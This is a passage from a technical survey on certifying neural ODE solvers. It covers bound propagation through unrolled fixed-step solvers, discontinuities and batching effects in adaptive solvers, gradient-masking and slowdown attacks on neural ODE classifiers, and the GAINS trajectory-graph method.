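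Branch-and-bound computes quick bounds first and splits the problem only where they are inconclusive. Splitting on the signs of ReLU inputs must end because there are finitely many sign patterns. Splitting the input set also works for smooth activations such as tanh, but it may never end if the property holds with no margin. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes input splitting in the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier, which processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) uses Lipschitz bounds on each piece, and its splitting reduces the overestimation to any chosen accuracy.

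In the worst case, the verifier has to consider all $2^{5120}$ sign patterns of the 5,120 ReLUs, or about $10^{1541}$. Most of these patterns can't occur. The 80 copies of a hidden unit receive nearly the same state from one evaluation to the next, and a unit that changes sign at most once has only 160 possible sign sequences instead of $2^{80}$. But the verifier has to rule out the other sequences itself, which requires tight bounds.

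### How the bounds loosen

Naive interval arithmetic loses precision here just as it does in a validated step. For $dx/dt = -x$ and $h = 0.1$, bounding $x$ and $h f(x)$ separately turns $[0.9, 1.1]$ into $[0.79, 1.01]$ instead of $[0.81, 0.99]$. The lower end, 0.79, combines the position 0.9 with the rate at 1.1, but no single state has both.

Each step multiplies the computed width by $1 + h$, and taking smaller steps does not reduce the final width. At time 1 the width is 0.519 for $h = 0.1$ and 0.541 for $h = 0.01$, and it approaches $0.2e \approx 0.544$ as $h$ goes to 0. For $dx/dt = -10x$ the limiting growth factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

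The fix is to track how each quantity depends on the starting state $u$. A linear-bound verifier stores lower and upper bounds on each quantity as linear functions of $u$, and substitutes the range of $u$ only at the end. Here both bounds are $0.9u$ after one step and $0.9^{10}u \approx 0.349u$ after ten. The resulting interval, $[0.314, 0.384]$, is exactly the solver's output range.

ReLUs bring back some of the loss. If a ReLU's input can have either sign, the verifier replaces it with two linear bounds:

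$$\alpha z \;\le\; y \;\le\; \frac{\overline{z}\,(z - \underline{z})}{\overline{z} - \underline{z}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The choice of $\alpha$ can determine whether a proof succeeds. In the two-step example, the output is $x_1 - 1/2 - y/2$, where $y$ is the second ReLU's output. With $\alpha = 0$, the verifier uses $y \ge 0$ and bounds the output by 0.5, which is too loose to prove the limit of 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, it uses $y \ge x_1$ and gets the exact maximum of 0. The "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to tuning these slopes.

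In a long unrolled network, losses of precision compound. A loose bound at one step widens the input ranges of the ReLUs at the next, so more of them can have inputs of either sign, and each of those ReLUs loosens the bounds further.

### All steps at once, or one at a time

A verifier can handle $N$ steps in two ways. It can enclose the states after the first step in a box, use that box as the input to the second step, and so on. Or it can treat the unrolled network as a single function of the starting state.

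The rotating field $(-x_2, x_1)$ shows how large the difference can be. Over 63 Euler steps, about one full turn, computing a new box at every step makes the box's sides grow by a factor of about 399. Bounding the whole network linearly means multiplying the 63 step matrices together before computing a box, and the sides then grow by a factor of only 1.39. Nearly all of this smaller growth is real, because the Euler solver pushes states outwards.

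Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, prove that for a wide class of verifiers, bounds computed on the whole network at once are never looser than bounds computed step by step. These verifiers solve an optimization problem in which each layer has its own constraints. Any set of neuron values that satisfies the constraints of the whole network also satisfies those of the step-by-step version, so the step-by-step version searches a set at least as large. The class includes complete ReLU verifiers and linear bounds that work backwards from the output. It doesn't include linear bounds that work forwards from the input, which gave tighter boxes step by step on an oscillator in the paper.

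The paper also tests the two approaches on a cart and pole. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units predicts the state of the controlled system 0.05 seconds ahead. Step-by-step boxes became too loose to be useful within 8 steps, while the whole-network bounds stayed informative for 30 steps. Unrolled over 30 steps, the network has 6,000 ReLUs, more than in the RK4 example, although the verifier used linear relaxations and not exact encodings. For the first 8 steps, the whole-network method took 161.3 seconds of solver time and the step-by-step method took 3.1 seconds. On a second model, which combined tanh and ReLU networks with a disturbance, a less computationally demanding linear-bound method gave bounds that were too loose after three steps under either approach.

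Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab suggest unrolling as many steps as the available compute allows. A verifier can process a long run in blocks of, say, five steps, with a new box after each block. If the property has to hold at every step, the verifier also needs sets for the steps inside each block, as *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) points out.

### Smaller steps make a deeper network

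A smaller step brings the solver closer to the exact flow but gives the verifier a larger network to check. For Euler's method, halving the error takes about twice as many copies of $f$. A higher-order method gains more accuracy per copy. The table shows this for $dx/dt = -x$ from a starting state of 1 to time 1. The last column is the size of the unrolled network if $f$ has 64 ReLUs.

| Solver | Evaluations of $f$ | Distance from the flow | ReLUs |
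|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, 10 steps | 10 | 0.0192 | 640 |
| Euler, 20 steps | 20 | 0.0094 | 1,280 |
| RK4, 1 step | 4 | 0.0071 | 256 |
| RK4, 2 steps | 8 | 0.0003 | 512 |

Euler's method would need about 630 steps to match the last row. For a developer who wants to certify the solver and also keep it close to the flow, RK4 with a few steps is the better choice on smooth problems like this one. The model has to be trained with that solver, because switching solvers after training can destroy the model's accuracy.

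A certificate for the solver alone is valid even if the solver is not close to the flow. A classifier trained and deployed with the same four Euler steps can legitimately be certified, and the proof is easier because its network is shallow.

### Published results

Exact encoding works for small networks and single steps. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, model a vehicle by one Euler step, $x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k, u_k)\,dt$, where $f$ is a ReLU network and $u_k$ is the control input. At every step, the mixed-integer encoding above finds the control that best follows a reference path while satisfying a safety constraint. They tested how long this takes for networks of different sizes and stopped any computation at 2 seconds, their limit for real-time control:

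| Units per hidden layer | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.033 s | 0.340 s | 0.884 s |
| 100 | 0.098 s | 1.654 s | stopped |
| 200 | 0.294 s | stopped | stopped |

Depth affects solve time more than the number of ReLUs does. With 100 ReLUs, the optimization took 0.098 seconds with one layer and 0.340 seconds with two. This is a problem for unrolling, which adds layers. The optimization was also easier than verification usually is, because the current state was known and only the two control inputs could vary. A 2-second limit suits a controller that has to act, and an offline proof can run for hours, but 80 layers is still far more than three. Li and colleagues likewise describe mixed-integer methods as suited to relatively shallow networks.

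Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, avoid long unrolled networks by dividing the state space into cells. In their models, a neural network gives the mean of the next state, and the dynamics include random noise. For each cell, linear bounds on the network enclose the possible means, which are used to bound the probability of moving to every other cell from below and above. The cells and probability bounds form a finite model, from which the method computes a control strategy and bounds on the probability that it completes its task, such as reaching a target without hitting an obstacle.

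The method took about 65 seconds and 1,500 cells for a two-dimensional system, 36 minutes and about 10,000 cells for a three-dimensional car model, and about two hours and 15,000 cells for a five-dimensional system whose networks had five hidden layers of 100 units. It refines only the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty, but a grid is still unlikely to work for a digit classifier with hundreds of state variables.

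Splitting the input set also helps when the controller is a network but the system it controls is not. On a simple two-variable system with a small ReLU controller, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) obtained sets five times tighter than the previous best method while using 150 times less computation. The paper also found that bounding the controller and the system separately makes errors build up quickly, which is the same problem as bounding $x$ and $f(x)$ separately in the Euler step.

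A fixed-step solver for a field that doesn't depend on time is also a recurrent network, because it applies the same function to its state at every step. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact reachable sets for recurrent ReLU networks without unrolling them. It uses hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with added binary variables, so a single hybrid zonotope can describe a union of many pieces. The user can cap the number of binary variables to limit computation. The method then scores each ReLU by the area of the triangle between its two linear bounds and relaxes some ReLUs to stay under the cap.

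Wei and Liu certify one Euler step. Adams and colleagues mostly use networks trained to predict the next state, as do Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab. None of the three papers unrolls a multi-stage method such as RK4. Their techniques apply to such a method without change, but their running times are little help in estimating how long certifying it would take.

### Proving one step for all steps

Some properties can be verified without unrolling the solver. Let $G$ be one solver step for a field that doesn't depend on time, and let $S$ be a set that contains all the allowed inputs and lies inside the safe set. If $G$ maps $S$ into itself, the state stays in $S$ after any number of steps. The verifier therefore only has to analyse one step, which contains $s$ copies of $f$ (four for RK4).

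This check has to cover all of $S$, not just its boundary as the invariance condition for the flow does, because a solver step can jump out of $S$ from the interior. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) propagates boxes through a ReLU dynamics network and proves that each computed box contains the true image, which is the kind of enclosure this check needs.

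Li and colleagues verify stability similarly. They look for a function $V$ that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and verify that $V(G(x)) < V(x)$ at every other point in a region around the equilibrium. The network, the solver step and $V$ together form one function, which alpha-beta-CROWN bounds like any other. The first code example in their tutorial computes bounds for one Euler step with $h = 0.1$, using a network with two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs.

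Finding $S$ is difficult because the set of collision-free states is usually not invariant. A vehicle may be outside the forbidden zone but moving towards it too fast to stop. Wei and Liu therefore search for a stricter safety condition that always leaves a safe control available. In 100 random collision-avoidance tasks, the original condition led to a violation every time and the stricter one never did. These tests simulated the vehicle with the learned Euler model, and Wei and Liu warn that the computed controls may be unsafe for the real vehicle if the model is wrong.

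### What the certificate covers

A fixed-step certificate covers one set of weights, one method with its coefficients, one step size, one number of steps and one input set. If any of these changes, the verifier has to run again, even if the change makes the solver more accurate. In the example of $dx/dt = x$, going from five Euler steps to six broke the bound of 2.5, so an engineer who increases the step count to be safe can invalidate the proof. A one-step invariance proof is more flexible because it holds for any number of steps of the same size.

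A solver's name doesn't fully specify its method. Several four-stage methods have order 4, and a library may use the name RK4 for one other than the classical method. The two agree on linear fields but can differ on nonlinear ones. If $T$ is not a whole multiple of $h$, the program may also shorten the last step, and then the unrolled network has to do the same. The safest approach is to build the verifier's network from the deployed code and compare their outputs on test inputs.

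The proof also covers only the states the solver computes. The unrolled network contains $x_1, \dots, x_N$, so a verifier can check that each one is in the safe set, but it would miss the cart that crosses the unsafe zone between steps. If the program reads a state between grid times, the library has to interpolate, and the interpolation becomes part of the function to certify. Linear interpolation adds only one more weighted sum to the network.

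## How adaptive solvers make the step size depend on the input

The input to an adaptive solver determines how many steps the solver takes and how long each one is, so a verifier has no single unrolled network to check. The solver's output can also jump at points where the exact flow is smooth.

### One adaptive step

An adaptive solver tries a step, estimates the error, and then decides whether to keep the result. To get the estimate, it computes the step with two methods of different order and compares them. The simplest pair is Euler's method and Heun's method. Both use the rate of change $k_1$ at the start of the step, and Heun's averages it with the rate $k_2$ at the point where Euler's method would land, so the two results differ by

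$$e = \tfrac{h}{2}(k_2 - k_1).$$

Heun's method needs both evaluations anyway, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. If the solver accepts the step, it usually continues from the more accurate of the two results. DOPRI5, a widely used solver by Dormand and Prince, pairs a method of order 4 with one of order 5 in the same way.

The user sets an absolute tolerance, atol, in the units of the state, and a relative tolerance, rtol, as a fraction of the state's size. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, give the usual formulas (this is a different team from the one behind *FI-ODE*). The solver divides each component of the estimate by its allowance and takes the root mean square over all $d$ components:

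$$\text{err} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{e_i}{\text{atol} + \text{rtol}\cdot\max(|x_{n,i}|, |x_{n+1,i}|)}\right)^2}.$$

If err is at most 1, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it goes back to $x_n$ and tries again with a shorter one. In both cases the new step size is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h\cdot\min\!\big(10,\; \max(0.2,\; 0.9\,\text{err}^{-1/(q+1)})\big),$$

where $q$ is the lower of the two orders. The local error of a method of order $q$ shrinks like $h^{q+1}$, so multiplying $h$ by $\text{err}^{-1/(q+1)}$ should bring err to 1. The safety factor 0.9 makes a rejection less likely, and the limits 10 and 0.2 prevent abrupt changes. For the Euler–Heun pair, an err of 4 leads to a rejection and a retry with $0.45h$, while an err of 0.25 leads to an acceptance and a next step of $1.8h$.

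Two solvers with the same method and tolerance can take different steps because they use error estimates differently. Zeqiri and colleagues add up the absolute errors of all components instead of taking a root mean square. The root mean square is more lenient when only one component has a large error. In a state with 784 components, that error can reach 28 times its allowed size before the solver rejects the step. The MODAX library, which Berry, Handley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accelerating massive ensembles of ordinary differential equations*, lets the user weight the components, and a weight of zero removes a component from step-size control. Its controller can also use the error estimates of earlier accepted steps.

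The solver has no earlier error to use when choosing its first step. The heuristic that Zeqiri and colleagues use during training divides the size of the initial state by 100 times the size of its rate of change, tries a step of that length, and applies the usual update rule to the result. For $dx/dt = -x$, the trial step is 0.01 for nearly every starting state. With the Euler–Heun pair and an absolute tolerance of 0.005, the update rule (without the safety factor and limits) then gives a first step of $0.1/\sqrt{|x|}$, so even the first step size depends on the input. It is 0.1 when the initial state is 1 and 0.05 when the initial state is 4.

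To stop at $T$, many solvers clip the last step to the remaining time $T - t$, so the length of that step depends on all the earlier steps. The solvers in MODAX instead step past a requested output time and interpolate back to it.

### What the tolerance controls

The solver compares the tolerance with an estimate of the error in one step. The estimate can be wrong, and errors can accumulate over steps, so a tolerance of 0.001 does not guarantee that the output is within 0.001 of the exact flow.

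For one step of size 0.1 on $dx/dt = -x$ from $x = 1$, the error estimate is 0.005, close to Euler's actual error of 0.0048. But the solver continues from Heun's result, whose error is only 0.00016, so the estimate is too large here.

The estimate can also miss the error completely. The vector field $1 - \cos(8\pi t)$, on which the step-refinement test also failed, is zero at every multiple of 1/4. If the first step is 1/4, both evaluations return zero, both methods leave the state unchanged, and the estimate is zero. The solver accepts the step, lengthens the next one, clips it to the remaining 3/4, and gets zero again. It returns the starting state, which is wrong by 1, and no tolerance setting prevents this.

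Even when the solver estimates the error of each step well, errors from early steps can grow. For example, suppose the Euler–Heun pair solves $dx/dt = x$ from $x(0) = 1$ to $T = 5$ with an absolute tolerance of 0.01, using the longest steps the tolerance allows. It takes about 160 steps, each with a local error below 0.0005. But the flow magnifies the earliest errors by almost $e^5 \approx 148$, and the final error is about 0.48, or 48 times the tolerance. A bound on the final error has to account for this growth, which the solver does not compute.

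### A jump in the solver map

A small example shows how the accept-or-reject decision breaks continuity. The Euler–Heun pair solves $dx/dt = -x$ up to $T = 0.1$, with an absolute tolerance of 0.005 and a first step of 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, this solver halves the step after a rejection and never lengthens it.

For a positive starting state $x$, the estimate is $h^2x/2 = 0.005x$. The solver therefore accepts the full step if $x \le 1$ and returns

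$$(1 - 0.1 + 0.005)\,x = 0.905\,x.$$

If $x$ is slightly larger than 1, the solver rejects the step and takes two steps of 0.05, which gives

$$(1 - 0.05 + 0.00125)^2\,x \approx 0.904877\,x.$$

The solver's output drops by about 0.00012 as $x$ passes 1. The exact flow, $0.904837x$, has no jumps. The solver's output jumps again at $x = 4$, where the solver starts to reject steps of 0.05 too.

The jump is tiny, but it removes properties that a proof might rely on. The solver map has no Lipschitz constant on any interval that contains 1 in its interior, because two inputs a billionth apart can give outputs 0.00012 apart. The map also reverses the order of some states, since 1 goes to 0.905 and 1.0001 goes to 0.904967. Checking only the endpoints of the input interval from 0.9 to 1.0001 would give 0.904967 as the largest output and miss 0.905. A fixed-step Euler solver avoids such folding if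 its step is small enough. Here each accepted step is one-to-one and preserves order, but switching between step sequences causes folding.

Looser tolerances allow larger jumps. With a tolerance of 0.1 and $h = T = 0.447$, the jump at $x = 1$ is about 0.011. For this pair and this equation, the jump is roughly $(2\tau)^{3/2}/8$ at tolerance $\tau$ when $h = T = \sqrt{2\tau}$, so it shrinks faster than the tolerance but stays above zero for any positive tolerance.

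Clipping the last step to $T$ causes no jump of this kind. If a small change in the input makes a step end just short of $T$, the solver needs one more step, but that step is so short that it barely changes the state.

### Infinitely many step sequences

The solver in this example can only halve its step, so it has only a few possible step sequences on a bounded set of inputs. A verifier could unroll each sequence and check it on the inputs that produce that sequence. An ordinary adaptive solver does not allow this, because its next step size varies continuously with the error estimate.

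With the same equation and tolerance, but the usual update rule, a larger $T$, and starting states $x$ from 0.5 to 1, the solver accepts the first step of 0.1 for every starting state. The error is $\text{err} = x$, so the next step size is $0.09/\sqrt{x}$, which ranges from 0.09 to 0.127. After the second step, the solver can be at any time from 0.19 to 0.227, depending on the input. Each of the infinitely many starting states in the interval has its own step sequence. Zeqiri and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a diagram of the reachable pairs of time and step size, which fill a whole region after two steps of an ordinary adaptive solver.

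The dependence on the input also makes the arithmetic harder. After two steps, the state in this example is

$$0.905\,\big(x - 0.09\sqrt{x} + 0.00405\big).$$

The vector field is linear, and every fixed-step Runge–Kutta solver for it is a linear map, but the adaptive solver's output contains a square root. For a ReLU vector field, adaptive steps mean that the solver map is no longer piecewise linear, so the mixed-integer encoding of a fixed-step solver does not apply. A verifier would have to treat the time and step size as variables and bound products such as $h\,f(x, t)$ in which both factors vary. Zeqiri and colleagues avoid this by certifying a modified solver with a finite set of step sizes.

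### Sharing a step size across a batch

Neural networks usually process inputs in batches, because this is faster on a graphics processor. The popular library torchdiffeq joins the initial states of a batch into one long state vector and solves a single large equation. Lienen and Günnemann (2022), in *torchode*, point out that the inputs then share one step size, one error estimate and one decision to accept or reject each step. The effective tolerance for one input therefore depends on the other inputs in the batch.

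With the halving solver, a start at 0.9 on its own passes with one full step and gives 0.8145. If it is batched with a start at 3 and the solver takes the root mean square of both error estimates, the combined estimate is 0.011, so the solver rejects the step for both and the output for 0.9 changes to 0.81439. Batching can also make the solver accept a step it would otherwise reject. The solver rejects the full step for a start at 3 on its own, but in a batch with 99 starts at zero, the combined estimate is only 0.0015 and the solver accepts it. In a batch of 100, the solver can accept a step even when one input's error estimate is ten times the tolerance.

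A certificate for such a model needs to specify the batch, because the output for one input depends on the whole batch. A proof about the model running on single inputs therefore does not cover the same model running on batches of 100. Lienen and Günnemann believe someone could build a batch that maximizes the error on one chosen input by manipulating that input's effective tolerance, though they did not try it.

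The library torchode keeps a separate step size, error estimate and accept-or-reject decision for each input, while torchdiffeq and TorchDyn use shared steps for the whole batch. The torchode paper compares the three libraries on a batch of Van der Pol oscillators, which need very short steps in some parts of their cycle and much longer ones in others. Because the oscillators have different starting points, at least one nearly always needs a short step, which shared steps then impose on the whole batch. Torchdiffeq and TorchDyn took up to four times as many steps as torchode.

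They also measured how long the solver's own code takes per step, leaving out the evaluation of the vector field for the learned models. This measures how efficient the code is, and has little to do with shared steps:

| Test (milliseconds per step) | torchdiffeq | torchode | torchode, compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillators | 3.58 | 3.21 | 1.63 |
| Network for physical systems | 3.9 | 1.71 | 0.91 |
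| Normalizing flow, forward | 3.4 | 1.5 | – |
| Normalizing flow, backward | 7.4 | 2.38 | – |

On the learned models, separate steps made little difference. For the network that models physical systems, torchode took 13.2 steps on average and torchdiffeq 13.6, with mean errors of 0.845 and 0.846. Lienen and Günnemann think this is because the learned equations need similar step sizes for all inputs. Sharing steps therefore seems to barely reduce average accuracy, but a certificate has to hold for every input and every batch.

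In 2026, Berry and colleagues described torchdiffeq as still advancing a whole batch with the step size of the input that needs the smallest steps. The diffrax library instead lets each input have its own step sizes.

### Attacks on the step sequence

In the decay example, a jump matters only for inputs near 1. Zeqiri and colleagues tested how often a small perturbation can change the step sequence of a trained classifier, using the first 1,000 MNIST test images. Their modified solver can only double, keep or halve its step, so a changed sequence means that it took a different one of these three options at some step. With an ordinary adaptive solver the test would be almost trivial, because nearly any perturbation changes the step sizes a little.

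Their attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps along the gradient of some target and keeps the total change within a limit. The target here is the solver's error estimate in each of the first two steps, rather than the usual classifier loss. The attack pushes each estimate towards the nearest threshold at which the solver would make a different decision. It succeeds if the step sequence changes at all, even if the label stays the same.

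The table gives the success rate when the attack can change every pixel by up to 0.1 or 0.2 of the brightness range. Certified training optimizes a bound on the worst-case loss over a range of perturbations.

| Training | Success at 0.1 | Success at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial, perturbations up to 0.11 | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Certified, perturbations up to 0.11 | 73.4% | 95.5% |
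| Certified, perturbations up to 0.22 | 65.2% | 82.2% |

The model with adversarial training (training on attacked images) still classified 95.4% of the images correctly under an ordinary PGD attack of size 0.1, even though perturbations of that size can change almost all of its step sequences. But if a verifier unrolled only the steps that the solver takes on the original image, its proof would omit some of the computations that the solver performs on perturbed images. This would be true of at least 65% of the images even for the most resistant model.

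### Robustness that came from hidden gradients

Adaptive steps can also make a model look more robust than it is. Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural ODEs resist attacks without any special training. They proved that, when the steps are small enough, a small change in the input changes the solution by at most a constant times that change. But the constant is exponential in $LT$, so it can be far too large to protect a classifier. Their measurements looked more convincing, since a neural ODE kept 90.6% accuracy under a PGD attack of size 0.3 on MNIST, while a ResNet fell to 0%.

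Huang and colleagues first obtained similar results and then traced them to the solver. They designed an ODE block whose exact flow is provably stable, meaning that a small enough change in the input changes the output only slightly, however long the flow runs. Replacing just the first layer of an image classifier with this block gave high accuracy under PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. They then trained both this model and an ordinary neural ODE with different solvers. The tolerance in the table is used as both the absolute and the relative tolerance.

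| Model and solver | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable block, Euler | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable block, RK4 | 92.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable block, DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.2% | 71.2% | 63.2% |
| Stable block, DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.3% | 63.9% | 46.2% |
| Ordinary neural ODE, Euler | 87.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary neural ODE, DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.4% | 42.7% | 13.1% |
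| Ordinary neural ODE, DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 87.5% | 36.2% | 7.8% |

The stability theorem holds for the block's exact flow regardless of the solver, so it cannot explain why the model's accuracy under attack is 71% with one solver and 0% with another.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which the gradient stops pointing towards inputs that would fool the model. PGD then fails to find such inputs even though they exist. During the attack on the ordinary neural ODE with tolerance 0.1, the end of the solver's first step moved from 0.262 to 0.244. At tolerance 0.001, the solver added a fourth step by the end of 1,000 attack iterations.

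The best evidence comes from attacks that rely less on this gradient. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a different loss function, and SPSA needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. A version of the stable-block model that kept 62.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD fell to 0% under Carlini–Wagner and 11.7% under SPSA. An adversarially trained ResNet was less accurate under PGD, at 45.2%, but kept 39.8% under Carlini–Wagner and 66.0% under SPSA. The stable-block model's high accuracy under PGD therefore mostly did not reflect real robustness.

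The evidence that adaptive steps caused the illusion is weaker. The fixed-step solvers covered the whole interval in one step ($h = 1$), whereas DOPRI5 took two to four. Each model also had its own training run. A fixed-step solver with three or four steps would have been a better control. Huang and colleagues suggest that looser tolerances hide gradients more. This fits their DOPRI5 results but not their results with an adaptive version of Heun's method, where accuracy under 20-step PGD was highest at the middle of three tolerances.

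The halving solver shows one way that following the gradient can miss a violation. Suppose the inputs run from 1 to 1.1 and an attacker wants an output below 0.9049. The slope is positive everywhere, so PGD moves the input down. If it starts at 1.05 and moves by 0.01 at a time, it ends at exactly 1, where the output is 0.905, and finds no violation. But an input of 1.00001 gives 0.904886. PGD misses this violation because the output jumps between 1 and 1.00001, and the slope on either side contains no information about the jump.

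Later results also suggest that PGD scores for neural ODEs depend heavily on the setup. On MNIST with perturbations of size 0.2, Chu and colleagues measured 93.6% accuracy for a neural ODE with standard training, while Zeqiri and colleagues measured 0.3%. They used different networks, and Chu and colleagues ran 40 PGD steps of size 0.01, while Zeqiri and colleagues ran 200 steps of size 0.025. A failed attack on an adaptive solver is therefore weak evidence that the solver map is robust, and even weaker evidence about the exact flow, which the attack never evaluates.

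### Changing the tolerance after training

The tolerance is a setting of the solver, not the network, so a user can change it after training. Zeqiri and colleagues report that Carrara and colleagues (2022) increased the measured robustness of neural ODE image classifiers by varying the tolerance at inference.

Changing the tolerance changes the solver map, so an image misclassified under the old tolerance may be classified correctly under the new one. In the decay example, lowering the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.004 moves the jump from 1 to 0.8. But an attacker who knows the new tolerance can search again, and that search may fail only because the gradients are misleading. Tuning the tolerance as a defence therefore needs testing with gradient-free attacks.

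### Inputs that make the solver slow

An attacker can also target the running time instead of the output. In the decay example, the solver evaluates $f$ twice from a start at 1 but five times from a start at 1.01: two for the rejected step, one for the first half step (which can reuse the rate at the start) and two for the second. From starts between 4 and 16, the solver needs four accepted steps.

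*AntiNODE* (Haque, Chen and colleagues, 2023) generates perturbed inputs that raise the solver's workload in this way. It reports efficiency losses of up to 335% in tests on two datasets and three solvers. The same inputs slowed other solvers and other network architectures, so an attacker may not need access to the target model. *SoK*, a later survey by Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues, places such attacks in a wider class that affects any deep learning system whose amount of computation depends on the input.

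When a server shares steps across a batch, one input that needs many steps can slow down all the others. For a controller that has to act every 0.1 seconds, a correct output that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Such a controller needs a proved limit on the number of steps as well as a proof about the output. The limit is easy to prove for a fixed-step solver because the number of steps is set in advance.

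An engineer can limit an adaptive solver by setting a minimum step size or a maximum number of steps. The solver then needs a rule for what to do when it reaches the limit, such as stopping with an error or accepting the remaining steps without checking them. That rule is part of the solver map, and a certificate has to cover the inputs that trigger it.

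## Certifying an adaptive solver

An adaptive solver is much easier to certify if it can only choose step sizes from a finite set. Zeqiri and colleagues use this idea in GAINS, short for Graph based Abstract Interpretation for NODEs (neural ODEs). They modify the solver this way, then compute an enclosure that covers every step sequence the modified solver can take on a given set of inputs.

### The controlled adaptive solver

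Like DOPRI5, the modified solver compares two methods at each step. Its error estimate $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute differences over all components, divided by the absolute tolerance. Where an ordinary adaptive solver would rescale its step continuously, the controlled adaptive solver has only three options, set by a whole number $\alpha > 1$:

- If $\delta \le \alpha^{-p}$, it accepts the step and multiplies the step size by $\alpha$.
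- If $\alpha^{-p} < \delta \le 1$, it accepts the step and keeps the step size.
- If $\delta > 1$, it rejects the step, divides the step size by $\alpha$ and tries again.

The error estimate for DOPRI5 shrinks like $h^5$, so $p = 5$. Doubling the step multiplies the estimate by about 32. With $\alpha = 2$, the solver therefore doubles its step only if $\delta$ is at most 1/32, so that the longer step should still pass. From a given time and step size, the solver can reach three combinations of time and step size after one attempted step and nine after two.

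The first step size must not depend on the input either. During training, the solver picks it from the initial state, as ordinary solvers do, and keeps a running average in which each new value has a weight of 0.1. After training, the solver uses this average as the first step size for every input. This also removes a division that the verifier could only bound loosely.

The solver clips its last step to the remaining time. It also has a minimum step size of 0.02 and allows at most two rejections after clipping. If it reaches either limit, it keeps the current step size until $T$ and accepts all remaining steps without checking the error. In the experiments, this happened only early in training.

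Restricting the step sizes does not seem to hurt accuracy much. On a one-dimensional test equation with 2,000 random starting states and eleven tolerances, the controlled version of DOPRI5 and the original had similar errors for the same average number of steps. On trained image classifiers, the controlled solver tended to take more steps at equal tolerances, but its errors were smaller when both solvers took the same number of steps. In theory, it needs at most $\alpha$ times as many steps as the ordinary solver if the ordinary solver never changes its step size by more than a factor of $\alpha$ at once. The usual limits of 10 and 0.2 on this change do not guarantee that condition.

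Zeqiri and colleagues also trained classifiers from scratch with each solver. With standard training, the controlled solver reached 98.8% accuracy on MNIST and the ordinary one 99.2%. On FMNIST (Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale photographs of clothing), the figures were 88.6% and 90.3%. They call such differences statistically insignificant because the one-standard-deviation ranges overlap in every setting. However, the printed FMNIST ranges do not quite overlap, and with three runs per setting, a real accuracy loss of one or two percentage points is possible.

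### The trajectory graph

Even with only three options per step, 20 steps allow about 3.5 billion step sequences. GAINS avoids going through them one by one by merging sequences that reach the same time with the same step size.

Each node of the trajectory graph is a pair $(t, h)$ of a time and a step size, and stores a box that contains every state the solver can have there. To process a node, the verifier applies one solver step to the whole box and bounds $\delta$. If the bounds on $\delta$ straddle a threshold, the solver could make more than one decision, and the verifier adds an edge for each. If an edge leads to an existing node, the verifier enlarges that node's box to cover the new states.

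The verifier always picks the unprocessed node with the smallest time, breaking ties by the largest step size. An accepted step increases the time, and a rejected step keeps the time fixed but reduces the step size. Every edge into a node therefore comes from a node earlier in this order, so the verifier needs to process each node only once.

The paper's example has $h_0 = 1/2$, $\alpha = 2$ and $T = 1$. At the first node, the bounds rule out doubling but not rejection. At $(0, 1/4)$, they rule out rejection. The rest of the table continues the example consistently with the paper's remark that all but the last two nodes branch. An asterisk marks an edge to a node that already exists, and $(1, 0)$ is the end.

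| Node | Possible decisions | Edges to |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1/2) | keep, reject | (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1/4) |
| (0, 1/4) | keep, double | (1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2) |
| (1/4, 1/2) | accept, reject | (3/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/4)* |
| (1/4, 1/4) | keep, double | (1/2, 1/4), (1/2, 1/2)* |
| (1/2, 1/2) | accept, reject | (1, 0), (1/2, 1/4)* |
| (1/2, 1/4) | accept | (3/4, 1/4)* |
| (3/4, 1/4) | accept | (1, 0)* |

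This graph contains nine step sequences. Following each branch separately would take 19 solver steps on boxes, but merging reduces this to seven. The longest path also has seven steps, so the solver never attempts more than seven on these inputs. Getting this bound from the graph takes almost no additional computation, and a controller with a deadline needs such a bound.

This method can handle the jumps in an adaptive solver's output. Take the Euler–Heun pair on $dx/dt = -x$ again, with $T = h_0 = 0.1$, a tolerance of 0.005 and starting states from 0.9 to 1.1. Here $\delta = x$, so the solver accepts the full step for starts up to 1 and rejects it above 1. The verifier applies both branches to the whole input set. The full step gives outputs from 0.81450 to 0.99550 and the two half steps give outputs from 0.81439 to 0.99536, so the enclosure runs from 0.81439 to 0.99550. The solver's true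 outputs run from 0.81450 to 0.99536. The enclosure is slightly too large because it includes the outputs of each branch for starts where the solver would take the other one.

### Counting the nodes

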